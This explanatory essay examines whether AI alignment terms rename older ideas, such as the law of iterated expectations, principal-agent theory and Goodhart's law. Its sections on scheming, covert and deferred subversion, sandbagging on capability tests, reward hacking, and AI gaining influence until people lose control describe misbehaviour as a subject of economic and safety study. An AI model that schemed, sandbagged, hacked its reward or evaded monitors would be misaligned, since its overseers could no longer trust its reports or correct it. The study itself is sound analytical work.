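# Alignment terms for ideas that other fields had already studied

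## What counts as reinventing an idea

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Resnik & Hosseini on Debatable Alignment* (2026), say its central problem arises when AI systems act against human values. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises a survey by Kirchner and colleagues that sorted the field's literature into five clusters: systems that take actions in real or simulated environments, systems such as classifiers and language models that mostly don't, theoretical foundations, governance, and methods for finding out what people prefer. Researchers still divide the problem up in different ways and give the parts different names.

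Much of the early writing came from a small group. In the 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that a machine more intelligent than people might pursue goals that harm them. Yudkowsky cited the mathematician I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had raised the prospect of such machines in 1965 and 1993.

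The Singularity Institute's researchers worked out most of their ideas on mailing lists, in forum threads and in conversation. They wrote papers too, mainly to gain credibility and to reach busy people who use peer review as a filter. Others in the same circle thought papers a poor medium altogether, and complained of delays of months or years, paywalls, tiny readerships and referees who reward conformity. So the work went online, first of all to LessWrong, the community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. A second site, the Alignment Forum, opened on 29 October 2018, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, and took over from a smaller forum of around 2015. It began with 50 to 100 members. By its third birthday several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, by the count in AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*

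Feedback on forums is fast but very uneven, and all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review, as the founders of a new journal for the field argue in *An Alignment Journal*. This matters for reinvention because referees are normally expected to tell an author when somebody has done the work before. On a forum, that depends on whether someone who knows the earlier work happens to read the post. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* in October 2026 that the journal was open for submissions.

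Alignment researchers borrowed some of their terms from other fields. Two of these, *policy* and *reward function*, come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores by trial and error. Suppose an engineer wants a robot vacuum cleaner to keep a house clean. The robot's policy is the rule that determines what its motors do next, given any set of sensor readings. The reward function is the rule that scores the robot's behaviour, say one point for each gram of dust it picks up, and training adjusts the policy to push that score as high as possible. Grams of dust are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the engineer uses in place of the goal of a clean house. Alignment researchers use "policy" and "reward function" as everyone else in machine learning does, so their use of these terms doesn't count as reinventing an idea.

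### The charge and the first objection to it

In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent?*, Arepo (2024) set out to test the accusation that these communities reinvent existing ideas. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, the rationalists are the community around LessWrong, and early alignment research drew on both. Arepo reported two common complaints about them. One is that their concepts have close analogues that academics have studied better. The other is that their members fix on a single academic notion and ignore its competitors.

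The proposed test was a crowd-sourced list. Each answer in the thread would name a community concept, and replies would map it to academic work, preferably with citations. A convincing match would confirm a case of reinvention, while only loose matches or no replies would count against it. The test is rough, since a lack of replies may only mean that no one who knew the relevant work saw the answer, but it turned up some instructive cases.

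Some supposed reinventions turned out not to be reinventions. Ulrik Horn suggested that psychologists had surely studied the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests a person takes into account, under other names. Another participant replied that the philosopher Peter Singer coined the term in 1981 and that it has long been standard in moral philosophy. Henry Howard cited a popular post about economic growth in poor countries as evidence that effective altruists were repeating work from development economics. But Erich Grunewald counted eleven mentions of development economics in that post, so its writers knew about the field.

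A critic can also be right that an idea has a precedent but name the wrong one. Arepo matched Yudkowsky's "cluster of thingspace", a picture of a category as a cloud of similar objects in a space of properties, with the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. Chris Leong thought the two were very different and suggested a much better match, Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblances, in which members of a category may share overlapping similarities but no single common feature.

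Differences in scale also made it hard to judge whether an idea had been reinvented. Robi Rahman had often heard that research on human extinction duplicates disaster planning and insurance, but looked into those fields and found that they dealt with regional catastrophes and had no serious plan for extinction. Arepo replied that the size of the difference depends on contestable assumptions, such as how much weight future people deserve and how likely civilisation is to recover from a lesser disaster. The thread also lists "Moloch", a nickname for coordination failures, and updateless decision theory, both of which remain in dispute.

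Ben Millwood objected to the exercise itself. If a concept came into the community from the academic literature, he wrote, nobody has reinvented it: "At worst it's rebranding the wheel". He granted that new labels may create jargon barriers, but he did not want readers to conclude that people on LessWrong don't know mainstream probability theory.

Millwood's point calls for separate words for separate acts.

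- **Borrowing** is taking an idea from another field under its old name and with credit.
- **Renaming** is giving a new name to an idea the author already knew from elsewhere.
- **Independent rediscovery** is arriving at an existing idea without knowing the earlier work.

A *coinage* is a new word or phrase for a concept, whether or not the concept is new. Renaming always involves a coinage and rediscovery usually does, but so does much original work, so you can't tell from an unfamiliar term alone whether an idea has been reinvented.

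Someone who rediscovers an idea has spent time on a problem that others had already solved, and may repeat mistakes that they had already corrected. Renaming an idea harms only the readers. Luke Muehlhauser described this harm in *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (2012), which discusses the long series of essays that became LessWrong's founding texts and that contain few citations. He wrote that some readers would think the community's views more parochial than they are, some would think Yudkowsky more original than he was, and anyone who wanted to read further would have trouble finding the related research. Muehlhauser, an admirer who thought most of the content was probably original, then supplied the missing references. He sorted them by how easily a reader would miss the connection, and kept a separate group for work that Yudkowsky had probably never encountered. That group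 includes a decision theory that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had published several years earlier.

Renaming and rediscovery can look the same on the page, because the difference lies in what the author knew. In another thread, *What are some ideas that LessWrong has reinvented*, one commenter complained that Yudkowsky's essay on the point of trade comes close to comparative advantage but never names it. Comparative advantage is the economists' explanation of why two parties both gain by trading even when one of them is better at producing everything. A second commenter offered to bet "at really good odds" that Yudkowsky knew the concept, and concluded that the essay might be badly written but was not a reinvention. The first replied, in effect, that the author's knowledge is of little use to readers if he doesn't share it. Both were right, since the second was talking about what the author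 knew and the first about what readers could learn from the essay.

### Jingle and jangle

For about a century, psychologists have had names for two kinds of confusion over terms. The *jingle fallacy* is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. Wikipedia traces it to Edward Thorndike's 1904 textbook on mental and social measurement. The *jangle fallacy* is assuming that two things are different because they have different names. It comes from Truman Lee Kelley's *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927). Kelley's example was "achievement" and "intelligence", which testers treated as separate traits although the evidence showed a large overlap between them. In 1995, the psychologist Jack Block complained that both fallacies "waste scientific time" and hide correspondences on which cumulative knowledge could build. Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in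 the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) reprints the passage.

Critics who say that alignment researchers reinvent ideas are accusing them, and their readers, of the jangle fallacy. These critics may commit the opposite error, the jingle fallacy, if they see a familiar word in an alignment paper and assume that the paper also uses the theory they associate with it.

### A worked example: conservation of expected evidence

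Millwood's own example was "conservation of expected evidence", which is small enough to check completely. Yudkowsky introduced the phrase in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (13 August 2007). It opens with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described the reasoning of their accusers. They took a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, since they believed witches took care to seem virtuous. Yudkowsky argued that this reasoning cannot be sound, because if an observation raises the probability of a hypothesis, failing to make that observation must lower it.

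The proof takes two steps. Let H be a hypothesis and E something one might observe. Either E happens or it does not, so the probability of H splits into two parts:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) equals P(E) × P(H|E), where P(H|E) is the probability of H given E. The other part splits in the same way, which gives

P(H) = P(E) P(H|E) + P(not E) P(H|not E)

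The left side is the *prior*, the probability of H before looking. The two possible probabilities of H after looking are the *posteriors*. The right side is their average, weighted by the chance of each, so the prior equals the expected posterior.

Now some numbers. A mechanic gives probability 0.75 to the hypothesis that a noisy pump has a worn bearing. With a worn bearing, a vibration meter reads high 96% of the time, and with a sound one it reads high 32% of the time. The chance of a high reading is therefore 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8. After a high reading, the probability of a worn bearing is 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.9. After a low one it is 0.03 / 0.2 = 0.15. The weighted average is

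0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75

which is where the mechanic began. The likely outcome raises confidence a little, by 0.15, and the unlikely one cuts it by 0.6. Weighted by their chances these come to +0.12 and −0.12. The mechanic has every reason to expect the reading to change the estimate, and no reason to expect it to push the estimate up on average.

The *law of iterated expectations*, which also goes by the name of the law of total expectation, is a standard theorem of probability. For a random quantity X (with a finite mean) and any information Y,

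E[E[X|Y]] = E[X]

Here E[ ] means the expected value, not the observation E above. The equation means that the average of the estimates one might hold after learning Y equals one's current estimate. Karthik Tadepalli showed in Arepo's thread how to get from this law to Yudkowsky's. Let X be 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The expected value of X is then the probability of H, and its expected value given Y is the probability of H given Y. If Y records only whether the observation occurred, the law becomes the equation for P(H) above. The older law differs only in being more general, since it also covers estimates of prices, temperatures or anything else with an average.

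The mathematics is settled, but people have argued about where the idea came from. Tadepalli found no acknowledgement of the law of iterated expectations in the essay or the comments below it. He also objected that Yudkowsky treated the result as a consequence of Bayesianism (roughly, the view that probabilities are degrees of belief to be revised by Bayes's theorem) when it follows from the axioms of probability alone. This is partly fair, since the essay gives no source and does not use the older name. But Yudkowsky did present the result as a matter of probability theory, and when a commenter pressed him in 2007, he answered that he was coining the phrase and was "certainly not the first person to point out the law". The only Bayesian part is the assumption that today's P(H|E) is what one ought to believe tomorrow on seeing E. That assumption is not new either, and Tadepalli pointed to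 lecture notes in macroeconomics that state the law for beliefs.

Muehlhauser listed Yudkowsky's essay among those with an obvious connection to mainstream work, and referred readers to any textbook on Bayesian probability. LessWrong's reference page on the idea, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives both older names. The case is best classed as renaming without a citation. There is no sign that Yudkowsky rediscovered the idea independently, though nothing in the exchange shows whether he had the textbook name in mind.

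The missing name quickly had an effect. Barkley, the commenter who pressed Yudkowsky, had searched the web for the new phrase, found only the blog itself, and told him that he was asserting a law "that nobody else is aware of". This is a clear case of the jangle fallacy: a reader looks up a new label, finds nothing, and concludes that the theorem behind it is new or suspect. The jingle fallacy appeared a few comments later. Yudkowsky called the law "normative", meaning that it describes correct reasoning, as psychologists who study bias use the word. Barkley thought the word referred to a statement about values and could not see what values had to do with the law.

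### Three questions for any pair of terms

Disputes of this sort go better when the participants separate three questions, because the answers can come apart.

1. *Do the two terms pick out the same cases?* The way to find out is to put both definitions side by side and look for a case that fits only one of them. For conservation of expected evidence there are such cases, all on the side of the older law, so the newer term names a special case of it.

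2. *Do the older results carry over?* A match between definitions is worth most when a body of theorems or experiments comes with it. Here one does. When evidence keeps arriving, the successive probabilities of a consistent reasoner form a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value, and mathematicians have proved a great deal about martingales. By one standard bound, a person who now gives a hypothesis probability 0.1 should see at most one chance in five of ever coming to give it 0.5 (0.1 divided by 0.5). Nobody needs to prove that again for "expected evidence". But the results carry over only where their assumptions hold, and two ideas can resemble each other closely while an assumption that the old theorem needs is false of AI systems.

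3. *Did the author know the older work?* Citations, drafts and the author's own remarks are the evidence here, and often they are thin. The answer decides who deserves credit, and whether the remedy is a footnote or a better search of the literature. It has no bearing on whether the idea is correct.

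## Principal-agent problems and AI scheming

Economists call the party that delegates a task the *principal* and the party that carries it out the *agent*. A principal-agent problem arises when the agent's interests differ from the principal's and the principal can't see everything the agent knows or does. Shareholders have this problem with managers, and voters with politicians. AI alignment looks like another case, with a person or company as the principal and an AI system as the agent. Alignment researchers have discussed the similarity for years, but they disagree about how much of the economics applies to AI and whether some of their own newer terms are needed.

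*Moral hazard* arises when a principal cannot see what an agent does after delegation, as when an employee slacks off. *Adverse selection* arises when the principal cannot see what kind of agent it is choosing. The classic case is George Akerlof's market for used cars (1970). Suppose half the cars are good, and buyers would pay 10,000 for a good car and 4,000 for a bad one but can't tell them apart. They will pay at most 7,000. If the owners of good cars want at least 8,000, they withdraw, and only the bad cars remain on sale.

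### A bonus at the gold mine

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates moral hazard with a gold mine whose owner can see how much gold the worker finds but not whether the worker makes an effort. The mine yields 2000 if the worker finds plenty of gold and 500 otherwise. A worker who makes an effort, which costs the worker 10, finds plenty with probability 2/3, and one who shirks does so with probability 1/3.

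A fixed wage gives the worker no reason to try, so the owner might as well pay nothing and expect 2000/3 + 2 × 500/3 = 1000. Suppose instead that the owner pays a bonus w for success and nothing for failure. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) lists the usual constraints on such a contract: the agent must do best by doing what the principal wants, must not expect to lose by accepting, and must never have to pay the principal. The first of these requires

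(2/3)w − 10 ≥ (1/3)w

which gives w ≥ 30. With a bonus of 30 the worker receives 20 on average, 10 more than the effort costs. That surplus of 10 is an *agency rent*, what an agent gains beyond its next best option because the principal cannot observe it fully. Expected output rises to 1500 and the owner's expected profit to 1480.

Rauba and colleagues report a bonus of 100 and a profit of about 1433 for the same inputs. The profit follows from the bonus, but 100 would be the lowest workable bonus only if effort cost about 33. This slip doesn't affect their argument.

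If the owner could see effort, paying 10 for effort and nothing for shirking would be enough, and the profit would be 1490. So hidden effort costs the owner 10. The rent exists because effort is hidden *and* wages cannot be negative. If the owner could pay 20 for success and fine the worker 10 for failure, the gap between success and failure would still be 30, so the worker would still make the effort, but the average payment would fall to 10 and the rent would disappear. Competition doesn't remove the rent, because a rival who offered to work for a bonus of 25 would do better by shirking, and the owner can work that out.

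### Hanson, Christiano and the child monarch

In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe that builds slowly. In the first part of his scenario, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as higher profit or fewer complaints to the police, and these goals drift away from what people want. In the second part, some systems come to seek influence for its own sake, until many fail together and people cannot recover control.

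The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He took Christiano to be predicting an agency problem so severe that people would end up far worse off than if they had never delegated, and he knew of nothing in the economics of agency to support that. He found it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in step with the value of the activity, so that people gain along with their agents. Economists' models already assume perfectly rational agents, "infinitely smart" ones in his words, and the rents in those models are modest. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to run the kingdom, and he suspected that the child would do better with cleverer advisers. He put the burden of argument on anyone who thinks that AI is different.

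Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, answered with examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, Richard III. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor under house arrest. Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, aged ten, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists study agents inside strong institutions, where courts and rivals punish gross betrayal. Hanson's conclusion therefore assumes that somebody will be able to punish powerful AI systems too. A commenter fairly objected that Armstrong had picked his cases, and that we would need to know whether child rulers fall more often than adult ones. The examples show that agents sometimes take everything, an outcome that the economic models leave out, but they don't show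 that cleverer agents are worse.

A stronger objection to Hanson's case, from another comment in that thread, is that no agent can be smarter than another in a model where every agent is perfectly rational. Economists may have "not found" smarter agents to be more troublesome only because they never looked.

For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the economics literature and questioned several contract theorists. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also found that a small change in a model's assumptions can change its result, so the models can't be used to estimate in general how large AI agents' rents would be.

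Carlier and Davidson also checked Hanson's reading of Christiano with Christiano himself, who said he expected ordinary agency rents. In his scenario, the damage comes later, when AI systems use the influence they have accumulated. Agency rent is too narrow a measure to include that damage. If a worker spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, an agency model includes the wages but not the shooting. Carlier and Davidson conceded that Christiano's original wording had invited Hanson's interpretation.

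Most agency models do assume that someone enforces the contract, but Carlier and Davidson were less worried about Armstrong's premise. They argued that if people could not hold AI systems to their contracts, people would soon notice and stop using the systems. This is poor reassurance about an agent that keeps to its contract until it no longer has to, because nobody would notice in time.

They also corrected the review's claim that economics confirms that agents *will* get some rents, changing "will" to "could". A reader had asked for a model that shows this, since a principal who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can sometimes leave the agent with nothing extra. The gold mine example supports the correction, because the rent there depends on whether the owner may impose fines.

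The last disagreement was about *unawareness*. In the older scenario of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, designers fail to foresee some catastrophic action that their AI can take. Most agency models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows every action the agent could take. A few models drop that assumption, but Carlier and Davidson expected little from them, because the harm follows almost immediately from the premise that the principal overlooked something. Hanson replied in the comments that real principals overlook things all the time, and that economists would have had every reason to model this if it explained much of what goes wrong. He argued that either unawareness about AI is of a very different kind, or such models would be a contribution and the people who want them should build some. He answered the complaint that the conclusions come too easily by saying that the same is true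 of supply and demand. He was right that a simple model can be useful, but the dispute was about how likely designers are to overlook a catastrophic action, and no model of this sort can estimate that.

### Are the new labels unnecessary?

Rauba and colleagues focus on vocabulary rather than forecasts. They mainly discuss systems in which one language model delegates work to others, but they apply the same analysis to a human principal. The models that receive the work see documents and produce reasoning that the supervisor never reads, and reading all of it would defeat the purpose of delegating. If the models' goals also conflict with the supervisor's, Rauba and colleagues consider *scheming* a rational response to imperfect monitoring.

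Alignment researchers use the term *scheming*, which *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. Earlier definitions covered only a strategy that a system might use during training. Rauba and colleagues discuss two further terms. In *covert subversion*, a term they credit to tests of language models that Alexander Meinke and colleagues ran in 2024, the system works against its principal now and hides it. In *deferred subversion*, it behaves well to gain trust and access, and uses them later. Rauba and colleagues say that these are simply moral hazard and adverse selection, respectively, and that both new labels are unnecessary.

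Covert subversion is at most a special case of moral hazard. It fits the definition because it consists of hidden actions after delegation, but so do other hidden actions. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) describes an AI service that charges by the token, the small unit of text in which language models read and write. Such a service has a reason to be wordy, overthink easy problems or quietly switch to a cheaper model. These are all moral hazard, even if the service isn't subverting anybody.

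The older results apply to scheming AI less well than the definition does. The mine owner knew that effort cost 10 and that the worker had two options. Someone who delegates to a scheming AI doesn't know what it wants and may not know what it can do. The owner's ability to observe the worker's effort was also fixed, whereas the threats listed by Balesni and colleagues include an AI that disables the controls on it. Without a known cost, a known set of actions and a fixed level of monitoring, the owner could not have calculated the bonus.

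Deferred subversion matches adverse selection less closely. A bad used car does nothing new after the sale, whereas a deferred subverter hides its type before delegation and acts on it afterwards, so it presents both problems in turn. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) covers this combination. It builds on Roger Myerson's 1982 work and looks for rules under which an agent will both report its type honestly and obey instructions afterwards. It singles out the "double deviation", in which an agent misreports its type and then disobeys. That term describes deferred subversion better than "adverse selection" does. The difference matters in practice because close monitoring during a trial period reveals nothing about an agent that is waiting for the trial to end.

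### What counts as the contract

Saying whether something happened before or after delegation requires knowing when delegation took place. Rauba and colleagues admit that "contract" is ill-defined for AI, and they cite Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, which drew on the economics of contracts that leave cases out. They suggest treating a model's public release as the signing. But Balesni and colleagues worry about systems that sabotage safety research or corrupt their successors' training data while still inside the company that built them. These are hidden actions during delegated work, even though no contract would exist yet if release counts as the signing. The first delegated task, inside or outside the company, would be a better dividing line.

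Bergemann and colleagues define the contract more precisely, as a published rule that connects what the developer observes, such as a score on a safety test, with what the model gets in return. The return may be a reward in further training or a set of permissions, such as which tools the model can use. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. A promised reward has no effect on a system that doesn't respond to rewards, but a block on certain actions still restricts that system.

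Unlike an employer, a developer also shapes the agent's type by training it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, regards this as a key difference between the two settings. Human agents have their own values, whereas an AI system has only the objectives that people program into it, and conflict arises because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. Adverse selection might then seem an odd diagnosis, since the principal made the type that it supposedly can't see.

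But developers don't necessarily understand the AI they make, and many principals did not make their agents. S. Phelps and R. Ranson, in a 2023 abstract posted under Hanson's article, argue that most people who use a language model get it already trained, and that further training can't remove the conflict of interest. They found that shopping agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives. Bergemann and colleagues assume that even the developer is uncertain about the AI's bias, the difference between what it aims for and what people want. In one of their models, training draws this bias at random from a range of possible values. If the AI can act freely, the expected loss is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. A training method can therefore do harm by being unpredictable as well as by missing its target on average.

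Training changes two other parts of the old theory. A worker who reveals an unwelcome type gets a worse offer or none, but a model that does so may be retrained, which gives it a reason to conceal its type that no employee has. Training also removes the wage floor. Rewards in training cost nothing and have no upper or lower limit, so a developer can attach any penalty to failure. The worker's rent of 10 depended on the owner being unable to do that. Agency rent therefore fits deployed systems that hold computing power or money better than it fits systems in training.

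### Models built for AI agents

Carlier and Davidson hoped that economists would extend the theory to fit AI. Fudenberg and Liang wrote in *Friend or Foe* (2025) that economic theorists had only recently begun to study misalignment. Several have since obtained results that were not in the older models.

Sreenivas and Larson stay closest to ordinary moral hazard. Their agent secretly chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to spend. (In the well-known multitask model, an agent divides its effort among tasks but has no choice of technology.) Quality rises with tokens towards a ceiling M, and the agent receives a share α of the value. Each language model has a threshold τ, the smallest share at which it is worthwhile for the agent to spend any tokens. If only one language model is available, the principal does best by offering a share of √τ. If M = 80 and τ = 0.04, that share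 is 0.2. Quality is then 64, and the principal keeps 51.2 of it. The agent gets 12.8, spends about 5.2 on tokens and keeps a rent of about 7.6.

When the agent can choose between a cheap model and a better, more expensive one, there is often a second threshold at which it switches to the better model, and the principal may do well to offer exactly enough to trigger the switch. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to open-weight models on two sets of test questions. Simple learning programs acting as principal and agent ended up close to the predicted contracts. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) adds inspection. If the principal can afford to check which model the agent used, the moral hazard disappears. The agent may even gain, because inspection can make it worthwhile for the principal to pay for an expensive model it would otherwise have avoided.

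Fudenberg and Liang study a hidden type instead. A doctor consults an AI without knowing whether it is friendly or hostile, and can protect patients only by choosing what the AI learns about them. Suppose 25% of patients need a treatment, and the AI receives a single attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest. A hostile AI can then cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients. More detail makes a friendly AI more useful but also makes a hostile one more dangerous. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) concludes that handing over every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment, but handing over particular kinds can be sensible with moderate misalignment if the AI is accurate enough.

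The result most directly relevant to scheming comes from Bergemann and colleagues, who study *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on tests of ability. They assume that an AI can pass for a weaker one but not for a stronger one. Economists had studied this kind of one-sided evidence since the 1980s. In their setup, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, and the AI aims too high by the amount of its bias. The developer tests the AI's capability and then sets a cap on its actions. If the developer knew the bias, the best cap would be the lower of the AI's capability and 1 minus the bias.

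Suppose that stronger models are more biased. A model with capability 1 and bias 0.3 should get a cap of 0.7, and a model with capability 0.8 and bias 0.22 should get a cap of 0.78. The stronger model can then gain by deliberately failing some tests to get the looser cap. No scheme based on test scores prevents this, and the developer does no better than if it skipped the tests and set one cap for all models. Now suppose instead that stronger models are less biased, with a bias of 0.1 for the stronger model and 0.18 for the weaker. The caps become 0.9 and 0.8. The stronger model has no reason to hide its capability, the weaker model can't fake a higher one, and the developer does as well as it would with full information.

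A developer can use this model to work out when capability tests are worth running, which the phrase "adverse selection" alone does not explain. The model is stylised and assumes that bias depends only on capability and that the developer knows how. Experiments are needed to find out whether bias rises or falls with capability. Bergemann and colleagues keep the word "sandbagging" but translate it into the language of mechanism design.

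Another case is a weak but trusted AI that monitors a stronger one. If the monitor can set the stronger system's rewards freely, it will steer that system towards the action the monitor prefers, and the monitor's bias will leave people worse off. The remedy is to limit the monitor to a fixed menu of reward schedules. Each schedule includes extreme actions that tempt the stronger system only when the monitor has misreported that system's bias, so a dishonest monitor loses more than it gains. The scheme requires knowing an upper limit on the monitor's bias, but not its exact value.

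In these models, the agent understands its environment. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) instead studies an agent with a mistaken picture of its environment. The principal has to offer a series of contracts to find out which mistake the agent is making.

Two further papers address Hanson's confidence in markets. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, let competition among firms determine which types of machine survive. According to an abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted under the same title in 2023, unless AI systems are perfectly transparent, machines that promote their own production destabilize every efficient outcome, and the only stable equilibrium pushes human consumption down to catastrophic levels. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, holds the agents' goals fixed and finds a milder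 effect. When AI agents divert computing power from useful work, wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable, which draws the agents back because they care partly about profit. But if diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits everyone, useful work becomes less profitable on average and the restraint weakens. An economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values, and their central estimates gave a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion, though these values are only the models' guesses. The high-diversion outcome also depends on two assumptions made specially for AI: that diversion raises the risk of a common loss, and that this loss does not affect the agents' reward for diversion. Hanson allowed that something special about delegating to AI might justify Christiano's fear,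 so Pinter's model doesn't refute him, but it does specify what that something could be.

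## Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Unlike the mine owner, who could at least weigh the gold, most principals can't directly observe what they want, so they reward a proxy. Long before alignment research existed, writers in several fields noticed that a proxy tends to become a worse measure once people are rewarded for it.

The British economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known statement of the idea at a 1975 conference in Sydney, where he remarked that a statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the early 1970s, central banks had begun to use the money supply to guide policy. Each bank picked the measure of money that had most closely tracked incomes, and hence inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart's conference paper, *Problems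 of Monetary Management* (reprinted in 1984), deals with Britain's troubles under a system of monetary control that the country adopted in 1971.

In 2018, a central-banking blog posted Goodhart's first-person account of the episode as *Goodhart's law*, without saying where the account came from. In it he calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that changing a policy changes how the people it governs behave, so relationships estimated under the old policy may fail under the new one. The wording most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

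The psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar point about social statistics. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. Manheim (2020) says in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart noticed it independently.

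Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", which describes organisations whose rewards encourage behaviour they hope to discourage. Universities, for instance, hope for good teaching but promote people for publications. In Kerr's cases the reward is wrong from the start, so the problem doesn't depend on a statistical regularity collapsing, as it does in Goodhart's law.

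### What the alignment terms cover

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the specified reward in ways its designers did not want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) repeats a much-cited example, in which an AI-controlled boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course. Reward hacking is also called *specification gaming*, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats the two terms as synonyms. Some researchers use *reward tampering* as a separate term for when an agent interferes with the sensors or memory that produce its reward. Skalse and colleagues count it as a special case of reward hacking, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other behaviour.

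Kerr's folly is the closest older match. Many of his cases become reward hacking if a trained system replaces the employee. Goodhart's law matches less closely. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses "Goodharting" only for cases where pursuing the proxy first helps and later hurts, and treats this as one kind of reward gaming. A system that finds a loophole on its first day of training has hacked its reward, although no regularity has collapsed. Conversely, a measure of money can stop tracking inflation without anybody trying to score well on it.

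Alignment researchers have mostly given Goodhart his due. Skalse and colleagues write that they are the first to define hackability but "far from the first" to study the problem, and they cite him. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote both Goodhart and Campbell, though not Kerr, and then divide the subject into four types:

- *Regressional*: choosing whatever has a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
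- *Extremal*: pushing the proxy to an extreme leads to conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.
- *Causal*: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. Somebody who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills may build so many that they slow the wind.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. In colonial India, the story goes, people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

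Goodhart's name is borrowed from economics, but the labels for the four types are new. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories don't match what Goodhart and the others originally discussed. Goodhart's own explanation was that the people under control change their behaviour to meet the target, and the authorities change theirs to claim success. This fits the causal and adversarial types, but the regressional type doesn't require anyone to react. An economist who assumes from the name that "regressional Goodhart" is about central banks is committing the jingle fallacy.

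### The optimizer's curse

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional type as M = G + noise, where G is the goal and M the proxy. Suppose that G and the noise are independent and that each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. On average they then contribute equally to a high score, so a proxy score of 3 implies an expected true value of 1.5. When both have mean 0, the general rule is

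expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in the 1880s after finding that the children of very tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler gave the name *optimizer's curse* to one of its consequences. Somebody who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate will on average be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because part of that option's lead probably comes from a lucky error. If three options are all truly worth 0 and the errors are standard normal, the highest estimate will be about 0.85 on average.

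Regressional Goodhart is therefore an old result under a new name. Manheim and Garrabrant trace it to a 2014 LessWrong post, Gregory Lewis's "Why the tails come apart", and mention neither Galton nor Smith and Winkler. It is unclear whether they knew the older work, but a reader who follows their references will miss its remedy. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the effect "cannot be avoided", while Smith and Winkler advise adjusting each estimate towards what one expected beforehand, and adjusting noisier estimates more. *Embedded Agency* gives the same advice, "just use Bayes", and calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form of Goodhart to beat.

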